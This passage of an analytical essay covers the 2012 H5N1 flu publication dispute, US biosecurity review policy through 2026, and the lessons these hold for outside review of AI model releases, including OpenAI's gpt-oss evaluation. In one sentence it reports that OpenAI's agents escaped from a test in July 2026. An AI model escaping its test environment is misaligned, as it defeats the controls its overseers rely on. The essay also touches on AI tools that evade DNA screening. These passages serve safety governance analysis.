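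The board also heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. Keim described it at an April hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). The officials were confident that publishing would add very little risk of misuse and that not publishing would have serious political consequences. Keim couldn't give details but mentioned fragile international agreements on pandemic flu. Ehrlich notes that countries that had supplied virus samples worried about the precedent of not seeing the results. Most board members were academic scientists who couldn't check the officials' assessment, because the supporting evidence was more highly classified than the briefing. They "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith", Keim said, and he thought it greatly affected their decisions.

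Finally, the board's preferred option, redaction, was no longer available. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had decided it was too difficult to share the details with selected readers and had essentially ruled out redaction, which left full publication or none.

It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. The briefing, the diplomatic consequences and the lack of a system for restricted access applied to both papers. Yet six members who accepted Kawaoka's paper rejected Fouchier's, so they must have been responding to something in the papers themselves. Keim's explanation was that Kawaoka had worked with a less virulent virus, as biologists prefer to do when they give an organism a new property, while Fouchier had started from the dangerous wild strain. This is decent evidence that the board was not just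 looking for a way out of an awkward situation.

It doesn't show why the other twelve voted as they did. Once redaction was no longer an option, votes could have changed even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger. A member who thought redaction was best, full publication second best and suppression worst would have supported redaction in November and full publication in March on the same evidence. Some of the majority may have reasoned this way. They told the government that a way to share sensitive findings selectively was urgently needed, and that results unfit for wide circulation would probably emerge very soon. Keim told the senators that the majority were "clearly still troubled" by the research.

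### The dissenters' case

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it, because his virus spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the wild strain it came from. They also doubted the paper would do much good soon. Mutations that appear in a laboratory may not appear in nature, so watching for them could distract from more important changes. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

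Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh and wasn't on the board, made a similar case to the Senate committee. Seasonal flu infects 10% to 20% of the world's population each year, perhaps a billion people. If an engineered strain spread that widely and were a hundredth as lethal as the recorded H5N1 cases, it would still kill about 0.6% of those infected, or six million people. Inglesby argued that the practical benefits were small by comparison. Laboratories analysed very few bird-flu samples in real time, and even if they found one of the mutations in a flock, the response would be to kill the birds, as in any H5N1 outbreak.

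Fauci replied that basic research produces benefits gradually, and that NIH would do very little of it if every study needed an immediate use. Inglesby agreed in general, but said that supporters of these experiments had promised urgent benefits. Inglesby's argument seems stronger. Participants at the WHO meeting had rejected redaction partly because they judged public health needs too urgent to wait for a system of restricted access. If the benefits would arrive slowly, there was more time to build such a system.

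The two sides also disagreed about what publication would add. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, quoted a flu virologist who said that only a handful of laboratories could repeat the work from the general outline, but that many could do so with the full details (Pandemic Information News, *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health*, 2012). Participants in Geneva had said that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details. Both statements can be true. Redaction would have done little to stop the most expert laboratories and more to stop everyone less expert, so its value depended on which group one feared.

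The virologist's remarks come from a letter that Osterholm sent to NIH on 12 April and that someone leaked the next day. Most of it concerned how NIH had organised the March meeting. Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes, set out his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the decision, and that nobody involved in controlling H5N1 on the ground spoke about whether the data would help. He also called the classified briefing incomplete and "useless", partly because it ignored the risk that careless or rogue scientists would repeat the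 experiments without proper precautions.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, answered it point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and had no record of comments from Osterholm, and that he had not suggested any experts. Osterholm maintained that he had tried to get some invited. Patterson also said that officials from the US agriculture department and the WHO had covered surveillance, and that the NSABB's own members were there to provide impartial expertise. She said many of those members had found the briefing thorough and helpful.

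Keim conceded more than Patterson did, telling the senators that the witness list was biased because the main speakers were the researchers, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals. But he thought the board had handled this bias well, because scientists routinely challenge one another's claims and the board had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours.

That is a good answer for the ferret experiments. Questioning Fouchier could expose weaknesses in his evidence, but it couldn't reveal what an absent critic would have said about surveillance in Indonesia or Egypt. It was no help with the briefing, where the members couldn't see the evidence. Osterholm's criticisms of the process therefore seem largely right, although they don't show that a better meeting would have reached a different result.

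Ehrlich, who also voted against Fouchier's paper, saw another problem in NIH's role. NIH had paid for the research and organised the meeting, and the head of its infectious-disease institute joined the debate as a non-voting member. A funder naturally wants the work it chose to support to be published. Ehrlich proposed replacing the NSABB with an independent commission that would have its own staff and budget and would limit the funder's part in such discussions. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board's credibility, because members sworn to confidentiality couldn't correct inaccurate leaks and press reports.

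### The Dutch permit

On 20 April the US health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice. This removed the last US obstacle to publication, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in the first week of May.

Fouchier still had to satisfy the Dutch government. In March the Dutch health minister had told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. The export rules control trade in goods and technology with military uses, but they exempt basic science, which Fouchier considered his work to be. He thought applying would set a precedent for censorship and considered submitting the paper without permission, but he applied under protest on 24 April, according to GBH's *bird flu scientist has applied for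 permit to export research* (2012). The government granted the permit three days later, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Of the bodies involved, only the Dutch government claimed a legal power to block publication. By the time it did, the original manuscript had been with an American journal and an American advisory board since the previous autumn, so most of what the permit was meant to control had already left Europe. The dispute also left the law unsettled. A Dutch court later backed the government, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

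The researchers had planned to pause for 60 days, but they did not end the pause until January 2013, a year after announcing it. They said that by then some countries had met the conditions for resuming the work safely and others were close. They had not specified at the start what would have to happen before they resumed, and they made the decision to resume themselves.

### What carries over to AI models

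The researchers' pause gives some hope that competitors can hold back together. They stopped voluntarily and kept to their agreement for a year. The journals also waited for months on advice they were free to ignore. But the field was small, its members knew one another, and most of them relied on public money. AI companies compete for customers, mostly raise their own funds, and could lose a lot by stopping for a year while a rival carries on.

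The journals' role has no real equivalent in AI. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish in *Science* and *Nature*, so the government could delay both papers by asking two editors to wait. A developer can publish model weights by uploading a file. Hosting sites could refuse the file, but the developer can use its own site, so outside advisers have to persuade the developer itself.

A paper is also harder to use than a model. Anyone repeating the ferret experiments would have needed a laboratory, materials and considerable skill. Someone who downloads a model needs hardware, but the model may supply some of the skill. The case for review before release is therefore stronger for a dangerous model than for a paper describing an equally dangerous technique.

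Other differences favour AI developers. Fouchier had already given his talk in Malta by the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, and copies were soon circulating among flu researchers. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, quotes Ebright as saying that "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified." A developer can ask for advice while its weights are still on its own machines. It can also test its model fairly directly, for example by retraining it as an attacker would, whereas nobody could ethically test whether the ferret viruses would spread among people.

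Developers can also already restrict access to a model by hosting it and keeping its weights private. The government had no equivalent for a laboratory method, because a scientist who reads it knows it. So the failure of redaction in 2012 is poor evidence that hosted access would fail. That failure is much more relevant to a developer that wants to give vetted defenders copies of the weights to run themselves. The developer would face most of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not resolve, including who qualifies, who decides, and what happens if one recipient leaks a copy.

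Redaction is sometimes feasible, even in biology. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins could not neutralise, withhold its genetic sequence. The discoverers had raised the concern themselves. Six people who had served on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, including Keim and Osterholm, discussed the decision in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013). They saw it as a sign that redaction is feasible for at least some publishers, according to CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*. Redaction was probably easier in this case because the discoverers were willing and the sensitive part was a single sequence.

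The H5N1 dispute can't show whether the board was right in December or in March. The dissenters feared a small chance of an enormous disaster, so even if nobody ever misuses the papers, that would fit their view almost as well as the majority's. Nobody can compare the outcome with one in which the journals printed redacted versions and health officials had to manage without the details. Disputes over papers on the 1918 flu virus, another bird flu and horsepox also ended in publication, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

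In December, the board recommended a compromise that depended on restricted access. By March, officials had given up on providing it, and the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. This suggests that a developer that wants outside advisers to have a middle option should have restricted access working before it asks for their advice.

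## What standing biosecurity review boards have achieved

The NSABB first saw the bird-flu papers after the experiments were finished, when it could only decide how much should be published. The US government has since focused mostly on reviewing experiments earlier, when an agency decides whether to fund them. Reviewers at that stage have more power than the NSABB had because they can refuse funding. But the strictest of these reviews covered only four proposals in seven years.

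### Who reviews risky biology

| Point of review | Who reviews | What triggers review | Can they forbid the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Agency staff and outside scientists, with a higher-level group for the riskiest proposals | A grant proposal involving dangerous pathogens | They can refuse the money |
| Institution | The institution's own experts, sometimes with local residents | Most work with altered genetic material or listed pathogens | Yes, at that institution |
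| Journal | Editors and referees, sometimes a special committee | A manuscript that might help someone do harm | Only in that journal |
| National advice (NSABB) | Outside experts whom the government appoints | A request from the government | No |

Institutional committees probably review the most research. A university that takes NIH money for research with altered genetic material must have a biosafety committee. NIH officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they wouldn't fund a proposal that the applicant's own institution had not approved. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that health agencies report the outcomes of their dual-use reviews to the White House but not to the public, so there is no public total of the projects these reviews have stopped.

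The figures GAO did obtain are hard to interpret. From December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs its own laboratories and funds others, told GAO that it had not turned down any pathogen research because of the risks. The lack of refusals might mean that FDA's reviews are a formality, or that they work, because its committees send flawed proposals back for changes and approve them only when satisfied.

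Outsiders may soon be able to judge the committees better, because since June 2025 NIH has expected them to publish their meeting minutes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed giving the committees a stronger role and expanding the safety rules they apply so that those rules cover all biohazards.

The US Federal Select Agent Program has legal powers that the other reviewers lack. Laboratories must register with it before they can hold or use certain listed pathogens, and some experiments need its permission. But listing a pathogen can hinder treatment of the disease. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that health officials saw a problem with listing the virus that causes COVID-19, because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced inspections and extra reporting during the pandemic. The law let officials waive those requirements for at most 60 days.

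The NSABB has had more influence on general rules than on the two papers. The government took most of its 2017 definition from the board's 2016 report, and included several of the board's 2023 recommendations in the 2024 policy.

### From lists of pathogens to dangerous results

The policy the government issued during the NSABB's March 2012 meeting required extra scrutiny of any federally funded project that used one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and seemed likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The funding agency then weighed the risks against the benefits and could decline to fund the project. Epstein notes that the policy would have covered the ferret experiments, but held research that could start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with a much milder worst case. A second policy, in 2014, set out what universities had to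 do.

In February 2013 the health department added a stricter framework for H5N1 research. Officials above the funding agency had to review the riskiest proposals, and each proposal had to meet seven conditions. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus to be created could also evolve naturally. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it protects hardly anyone, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

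Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 led to a much broader halt, although none of them involved experiments of this kind. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. In October the government stopped funding research that was likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until a new policy was ready, and agency heads could exempt urgent work.

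The health department took more than three years to write that policy. The framework of December 2017 applied to any research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Whether it covered an experiment no longer depended on the starting pathogen, but on the one the experiment was expected to produce. This was an improvement because nobody can list a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

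Accounts differ on whether the department could forbid funding. Epstein writes that an agency could not fund a proposal the department had rejected, while The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* describes the department's decision as a nonbinding recommendation. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, since nothing in the published outcomes suggests that NIH ever overrode a refusal.

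### Four reviews in seven years

In 2018 the department reviewed two projects that the pause had frozen, and approved them after changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. The third project, reviewed in 2019, was part of a network of flu research centres. NIH funded the safer parts and left out the rest, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the office that coordinated the reviews. The fourth, reviewed in 2024, was mainly work on enhanced pathogens, and NIH did not fund it.

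The reviewers made a difference in every case they saw, but they saw few. Epstein reports that the low total surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition, but Epstein still thinks the answers point to dozens of institutions. Either many professionals didn't understand the rule or most of the relevant research never reached the department.

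The process for choosing cases gives some support to the second explanation. The department reviewed only research that a funding agency referred to it, and GAO found in 2023 that agencies had no standard for deciding what "reasonably anticipated" meant. NIH made this kind of judgement about coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that neither the pause nor the framework applied, but required the researchers to stop and report back if the altered viruses grew much better than the original. NIH has said that this project couldn't have produced the virus that causes COVID-19. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make that decision under such a vague rule. But it meant that the agency funding the research also decided whether the department would review it.

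The number may also be low because the framework prevented some risky experiments before they could be counted. When the NIH institute that funds most of this research thought a proposal needed the department's review, researchers could go through the review, remove or change the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Some presumably changed their plans, but nobody has published how often this happened.

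Secrecy makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* complained that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public or describing how it decided. In 2023, GAO asked the department to publish more about who took part in its reviews and how they applied the criteria. The department had not done so by December 2025.

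### The ban of July 2026

In May 2024 the White House merged the older rules into one policy, due to take effect a year later. The new policy ended the exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. It also dropped the condition that an enhanced pathogen must be a plausible source of a future pandemic, a change Epstein found hard to explain. Many microbiologists had the opposite worry. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response to the NSABB's recommendations, warned that needless reviews would slow important research unless the rules spelled out which experiments needed review.

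The policy was never properly tested. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order targeted work that makes pathogens more harmful. NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines in the order had passed without a new policy.

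The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Research with only the potential for such a result goes to a new independent review body, which should check that the ban doesn't cover the project and then give the funding agency a recommendation within 90 days. Reviewers could let dangerous research go ahead with safeguards under the 2017 framework, but their main job now is to decide whether the ban covers a project.

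The policy deals with some of the old framework's weaknesses. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might be covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The review body must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The funding agency still makes the final decision, so the review body can't forbid anything itself. U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO describes the board in such bills as one that would approve federal funding.

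Scientists on both sides of the debate over how strict the rules should be have criticised the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网 reported. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to frighten people away from all infectious-disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness.

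How strict the policy is will depend on people who may not have started work. Agencies were supposed to set up the review body by 18 October and issue detailed guidance by 17 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. ASPR's *Research Reviews* says that a federally funded research centre will run the new body and that details will follow, but it lists no reviews by that body. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so the tuberculosis projects are still waiting.

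### Horsepox: plenty of review, and nobody refused

The best-known case of work going ahead after review is the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to exist in nature. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, rebuilt the virus using DNA they bought from a commercial supplier. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox isn't considered a serious danger to people, but critics objected because the project seemed to show how someone could recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

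The researchers consulted their university and Canadian regulators before the project began, and none of them stopped it. A WHO committee heard about the result in 2016 and noted in its report that the regulators may not have fully appreciated the work's significance. The regulators were used to judging whether a laboratory could handle a virus safely. It was harder to judge what other people would learn from the experiment, and nobody was clearly responsible for doing that.

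Journals had the last chance to limit what became public. *Science* rejected the paper, telling the authors that it offered too little new biological knowledge to justify the administrative burden of a dual-use review. *Nature Communications* also rejected it. *PLOS ONE* then sent the manuscript to its dual-use research committee, which agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, and published the paper in January 2018.

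A month later, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might be a case of the unilateralist's curse, both among the laboratories that could have made the virus and among the journals that could have published the paper.

Noyce and Evans replied in *PLOS Pathogens* that the experiment had changed less than their critics believed. Scientists had made other viruses from synthetic DNA years earlier, so experts already had good reason to think a poxvirus could be made the same way. Noyce and Evans thought it better to show this openly, so that governments could prepare, than to leave people with a false sense of security. They also pointed to the need for better vaccines. The journal's committee had similarly judged that the paper added little to what was already public and might help vaccine development.

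This argument about marginal risk is reasonable, within limits. But the researchers also claimed that governments needed a demonstration to take the threat seriously. If officials found a working example more convincing than a theoretical possibility, someone with bad intentions might too. The vaccine is a better reason for making the virus than for publishing the method, since Tonix could have developed a vaccine and shown its data to regulators in confidence.

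Lewis's argument is also limited, because two rejections don't show that two journals thought the paper too dangerous. Leading journals turn down most of what they receive, and *Science* gave the paper's modest novelty as part of its reason. *PLOS ONE* would have learned more by asking the other editors why they had refused. A committee can't correct for the unilateralist's curse if it doesn't know who has already declined the manuscript.

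The US policy of July 2026 would rule out federal money for rebuilding an extinct pathogen if the work could do serious harm to society, and it counts dangerous information as a possible harm. But it wouldn't have applied to Evans's team, which worked in Canada with private money. The White House's 5 November policy on DNA orders has a similar gap. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen every order of a certain length, check their customers and report suspicious requests. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the standards but points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from other suppliers. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening.

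### A middle option for dangerous data

A paper on DNA screening software shows how restricted sharing can work. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise some dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them. The team had worked confidentially with the software's makers for months, and the resulting updates closed most of the gap before the paper came out.

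Readers needed to know about the weakness, and other researchers needed to be able to check the results. But the full data and methods could have helped someone get an order past the remaining checks. The authors published the main findings and put the sensitive material under tiered access, in which the more hazardous parts are harder to obtain. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, holds the material. Applicants must show who they are and why they need it, experts assess the request, and successful applicants agree to conditions on its use. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the system running. According to the company, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

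No organisation was ready to manage restricted access to the bird-flu papers in 2012, and IBBIS only launched in 2024. The 2025 authors planned for restricted access themselves, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already submitted complete manuscripts when it was proposed to them.

The newer case was easier in some ways. Most of the people who needed the data worked in the small field of screening, whereas health officials and laboratories in many countries had a claim to the H5N1 results. The authors and the journal also both wanted the restrictions. However, recipients can still pass on the data. Journals now have the option of restricting access through IBBIS, but it is too early to say how well it will judge requests, or whether it can do so fast enough to be useful.

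### Which features suit AI releases

Early review is worth copying. In the 2019 flu case, reviewers could separate the risky experiments from the safer ones because nobody had done them yet. An AI developer has a similar choice before training, such as whether to train a model to find security flaws, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Outside advice is easier to follow at that stage than after the company has spent the money and announced a release date. A developer can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, though, so it would need a second review once it has test results. Reviewers should also follow the change that the NSABB brought about in 2017 and look at what the finished model can do, since a list of worrying model sizes or training methods will go out of date.

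Somebody other than the developer also has to check whether a model needs review. The 2017 framework depended on funding agencies to refer their own projects, and they referred four. An AI company would have a stronger reason than NIH to decide that its model falls just below the threshold. The random audits in the 2026 policy are a sensible way to deal with this. A developer could similarly let outsiders examine some of the models it has judged not to need review, and its evidence for that judgement.

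GAO says independent reviewers should be structurally separate from those they oversee. In biology, review has moved slowly in that direction, from the funding agency to the department above it and now, on paper, to an outside body. For AI, GAO's standard rules out a committee that the developer can dismiss, and probably one made up of its competitors. But GAO also requires technical expertise, and in a young field many of the people who have it work for an AI company, have recently left one or hope to join one.

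The power to stop a project matters because it makes researchers listen to reviewers earlier. Researchers changed their plans for the department's reviewers because they needed the funding. That power does harm when the criteria for using it are vague, as the suspended tuberculosis projects show. A board that can block an AI release should have a narrowly defined scope, a deadline for its decision, and an obligation to publish its reasons.

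In US biology, most of the power to stop research comes from public funding, and that power won't transfer to AI, because a company funded by investors and customers has no grant to lose. The government could attach conditions to its own AI contracts, but a developer could turn those contracts down. Epstein notes that even in biology, the executive branch can't control privately funded research without authority from Congress. The Select Agent Program is therefore a closer model for AI than the funding rules, because its power comes from a law about dangerous material that applies regardless of who pays for the research. But that law is easier to enforce than a similar one for AI would be, since a pathogen has to be kept in a laboratory that inspectors can visit, while a copy of a model's weights could be on almost any server.

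Journals are no better as an example for reviewing AI releases. Developers can release a model without a journal, and even scientists, who do need one to publish, can submit to a third after two have refused, as the horsepox team did.

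## Consulting others before releasing an AI model

An AI developer that wants a second opinion on a release has to arrange most of the process itself, including choosing the advisers, deciding what they may see and setting their deadline. If it has already promised customers a launch date, the advice may not change its plans.

### Whom to ask, and what it costs

| Whom to ask | What they can add | Main difficulty |
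|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Whether they hold a similar model, and why they haven't published it | Competition law, and an interest in slowing a competitor |
| Outside testers | Fresh measurements, and flaws in the developer's methods | Dependence on the developer for access and often for pay |
| Government institutes | Knowledge of real attackers | Secret evidence that nobody else can check |
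| Likely victims, such as hospitals and software maintainers | How long they would need to prepare | A warning may leak to attackers |
| Likely beneficiaries, such as university laboratories | What hosted access doesn't let them do | They bear little of the risk |

Rivals are the obvious people to ask when checking for the unilateralist's curse, because they can say whether they decided against a similar release or never considered one. But in the US and the EU, an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can be illegal, even if its purpose is safety. A rival can still help without agreeing to anything, by describing what its tests found and leaving the developer to decide. A government institute could also collect such findings from several companies without passing on their launch dates. Lawyers would still want to check the arrangement, which takes time.

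OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so this kind of exchange is possible. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that such tests work better when organisations share what they have learned, because no single team can think of every useful test. But the models the two companies tested were already on sale. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 only after Z.ai had published it, when Anthropic could use the results to warn defenders but not to influence the release.

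Outside testers need to see the model early and again just before release, because further training can change it after they have finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that testers of o3, including the US and UK government institutes, had received both early versions and the final candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers in biology and hacking had versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the model's reasoning.

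OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the results. That rule helps, but testers who hope to be invited back still have a reason to please the company.

For an open release, the confidentiality terms seem the bigger problem. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, results from a model that isn't yet public count as confidential. A tester who thinks the release is a mistake therefore needs written permission to say so publicly before the model is out. Criticism after the release can still persuade a company to withdraw a hosted model, but if the company publishes the weights, the tester becomes free to speak only when it is too late to prevent the release. A better contract would let testers take a serious disagreement to the company's board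 or to a government institute before the release.

Government institutes may know more about attackers than anyone else, but the developer may have to take their conclusions on trust, as the biosecurity board did with its intelligence briefing. A government might also want a good hacking tool for itself, which could affect its advice about who else should have one.

The people who would deal with the damage know things that testers don't, such as how many months a hospital needs to install a security fix. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The people who would benefit from a release deserve a hearing too. A laboratory that needs to inspect the weights has a stronger case for an open release than a company that an API would serve equally well. Both groups have a stake in the decision, so it is more useful to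 ask them about their own circumstances than to ask whether to release the model.

Each extra adviser makes a leak more likely, but few advisers need a copy of the weights. A software maintainer may need only a description of what the model can do. A tester who wants to retrain the model can do so on the developer's servers.

The best time to consult others is probably after the developer has its first test results and before it announces anything. Before training, they can examine little except the choice of what to train the model to do. Once customers are waiting, each week of delay is harder to accept, and only very alarming advice will change the plan.

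### The review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI asked METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), SecureBio, and Daniel Kang (a computer scientist who studies AI hacking) to check whether its worst-case fine-tuning was a fair imitation of what a hostile user could do. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that they received an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

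Few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat OpenAI's retraining, which is why nobody did and why OpenAI asked for a review of its methods. But testers can examine a model without training it. SecureBio, for example, tested the version that OpenAI had already retrained.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had labelled highly urgent. It added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, updated a virology test, tried a stronger setup for the hacking tests and clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources. It also added a test of protocol debugging that used unpublished material. This was almost certainly TroubleshootingBench, which gave the clearest sign that gpt-oss was ahead of other open models. It is a good sign that the reviewers improved the evidence in a way that was inconvenient for OpenAI.

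OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model try several times and keep its best attempt. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little more from repeating it.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA, one of its biology tests, in deciding whether a model was dangerous, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
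- They wanted to know how well an open model could fill the gaps where a closed model refuses to help. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious requests.

Declining the comparison with closed models seems the most damaging of these decisions. An attacker can already use a closed model for much of a project, so a large part of what an open model adds is the help that closed ones refuse. OpenAI's reason for declining is sound but limited, and it also means that most of OpenAI's tests couldn't measure this added help. The model card doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't act on eight less urgent recommendations.

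The review was narrow. METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations, reports that OpenAI would consider a suggestion only if it proposed additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data that OpenAI could get. Fourteen business days is enough time to add a benchmark but hardly enough to recruit novices and test whether the model helps them in a laboratory. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should publish the model at all.

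SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the review, and OpenAI ran the comparisons with them itself. Those comparisons were important to OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. Outside advice can go out of date within weeks, and a developer that updates it alone loses some of the benefit of consulting others.

METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, this group makes recommendations, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. The outside reviewers could therefore only advise the people who had the power to stop the release. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" threshold.

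### What developers do now

OpenAI tightened its internal reviews after its agents escaped from a test in July 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's progress into the stages of research, staff use and public release. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

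Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how well the model follows its developers' intentions and how easily they can monitor it. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and it publishes the results for the most advanced models. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers and looks again at any alerts from when staff were using the model.

It is sensible to review a model when staff are using it, since real work can reveal behaviour that tests miss and the company can still switch the model off. But some of the protections for public release, such as screening requests and investigating suspicious accounts, work only for hosted models. A company that used this procedure for an open model would need a much stricter review before releasing it.

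OpenAI also began a pilot in November with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure workplace on the company's premises and includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These are the right problems to work on, but the pilot is too new to show what happens when an assessor strongly objects to a release.

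Thinking Machines, which develops open models, has published something close to a release rule. It plans to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and to widen access only when the evidence supports it. The company admits that this standard is incomplete. It hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify each step or require it to stop, though it plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it has followed its own rule.

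Other open developers had disclosed less when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reviewed them in mid-2025 for *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Meta had a safety framework but released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against it. Mistral's framework covered screening what users type, but no further testing of capabilities. According to the review, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar to gpt-oss within weeks of it, without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested carefully and kept the results private, but outsiders couldn't check. By June 2026 more companies had safety policies, but Zhang still judged the policies' real-world effectiveness largely untested.

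### Who can intervene by law

| Place | Hosted models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict it and fine its provider | The same powers apply, but they can't remove downloaded copies |
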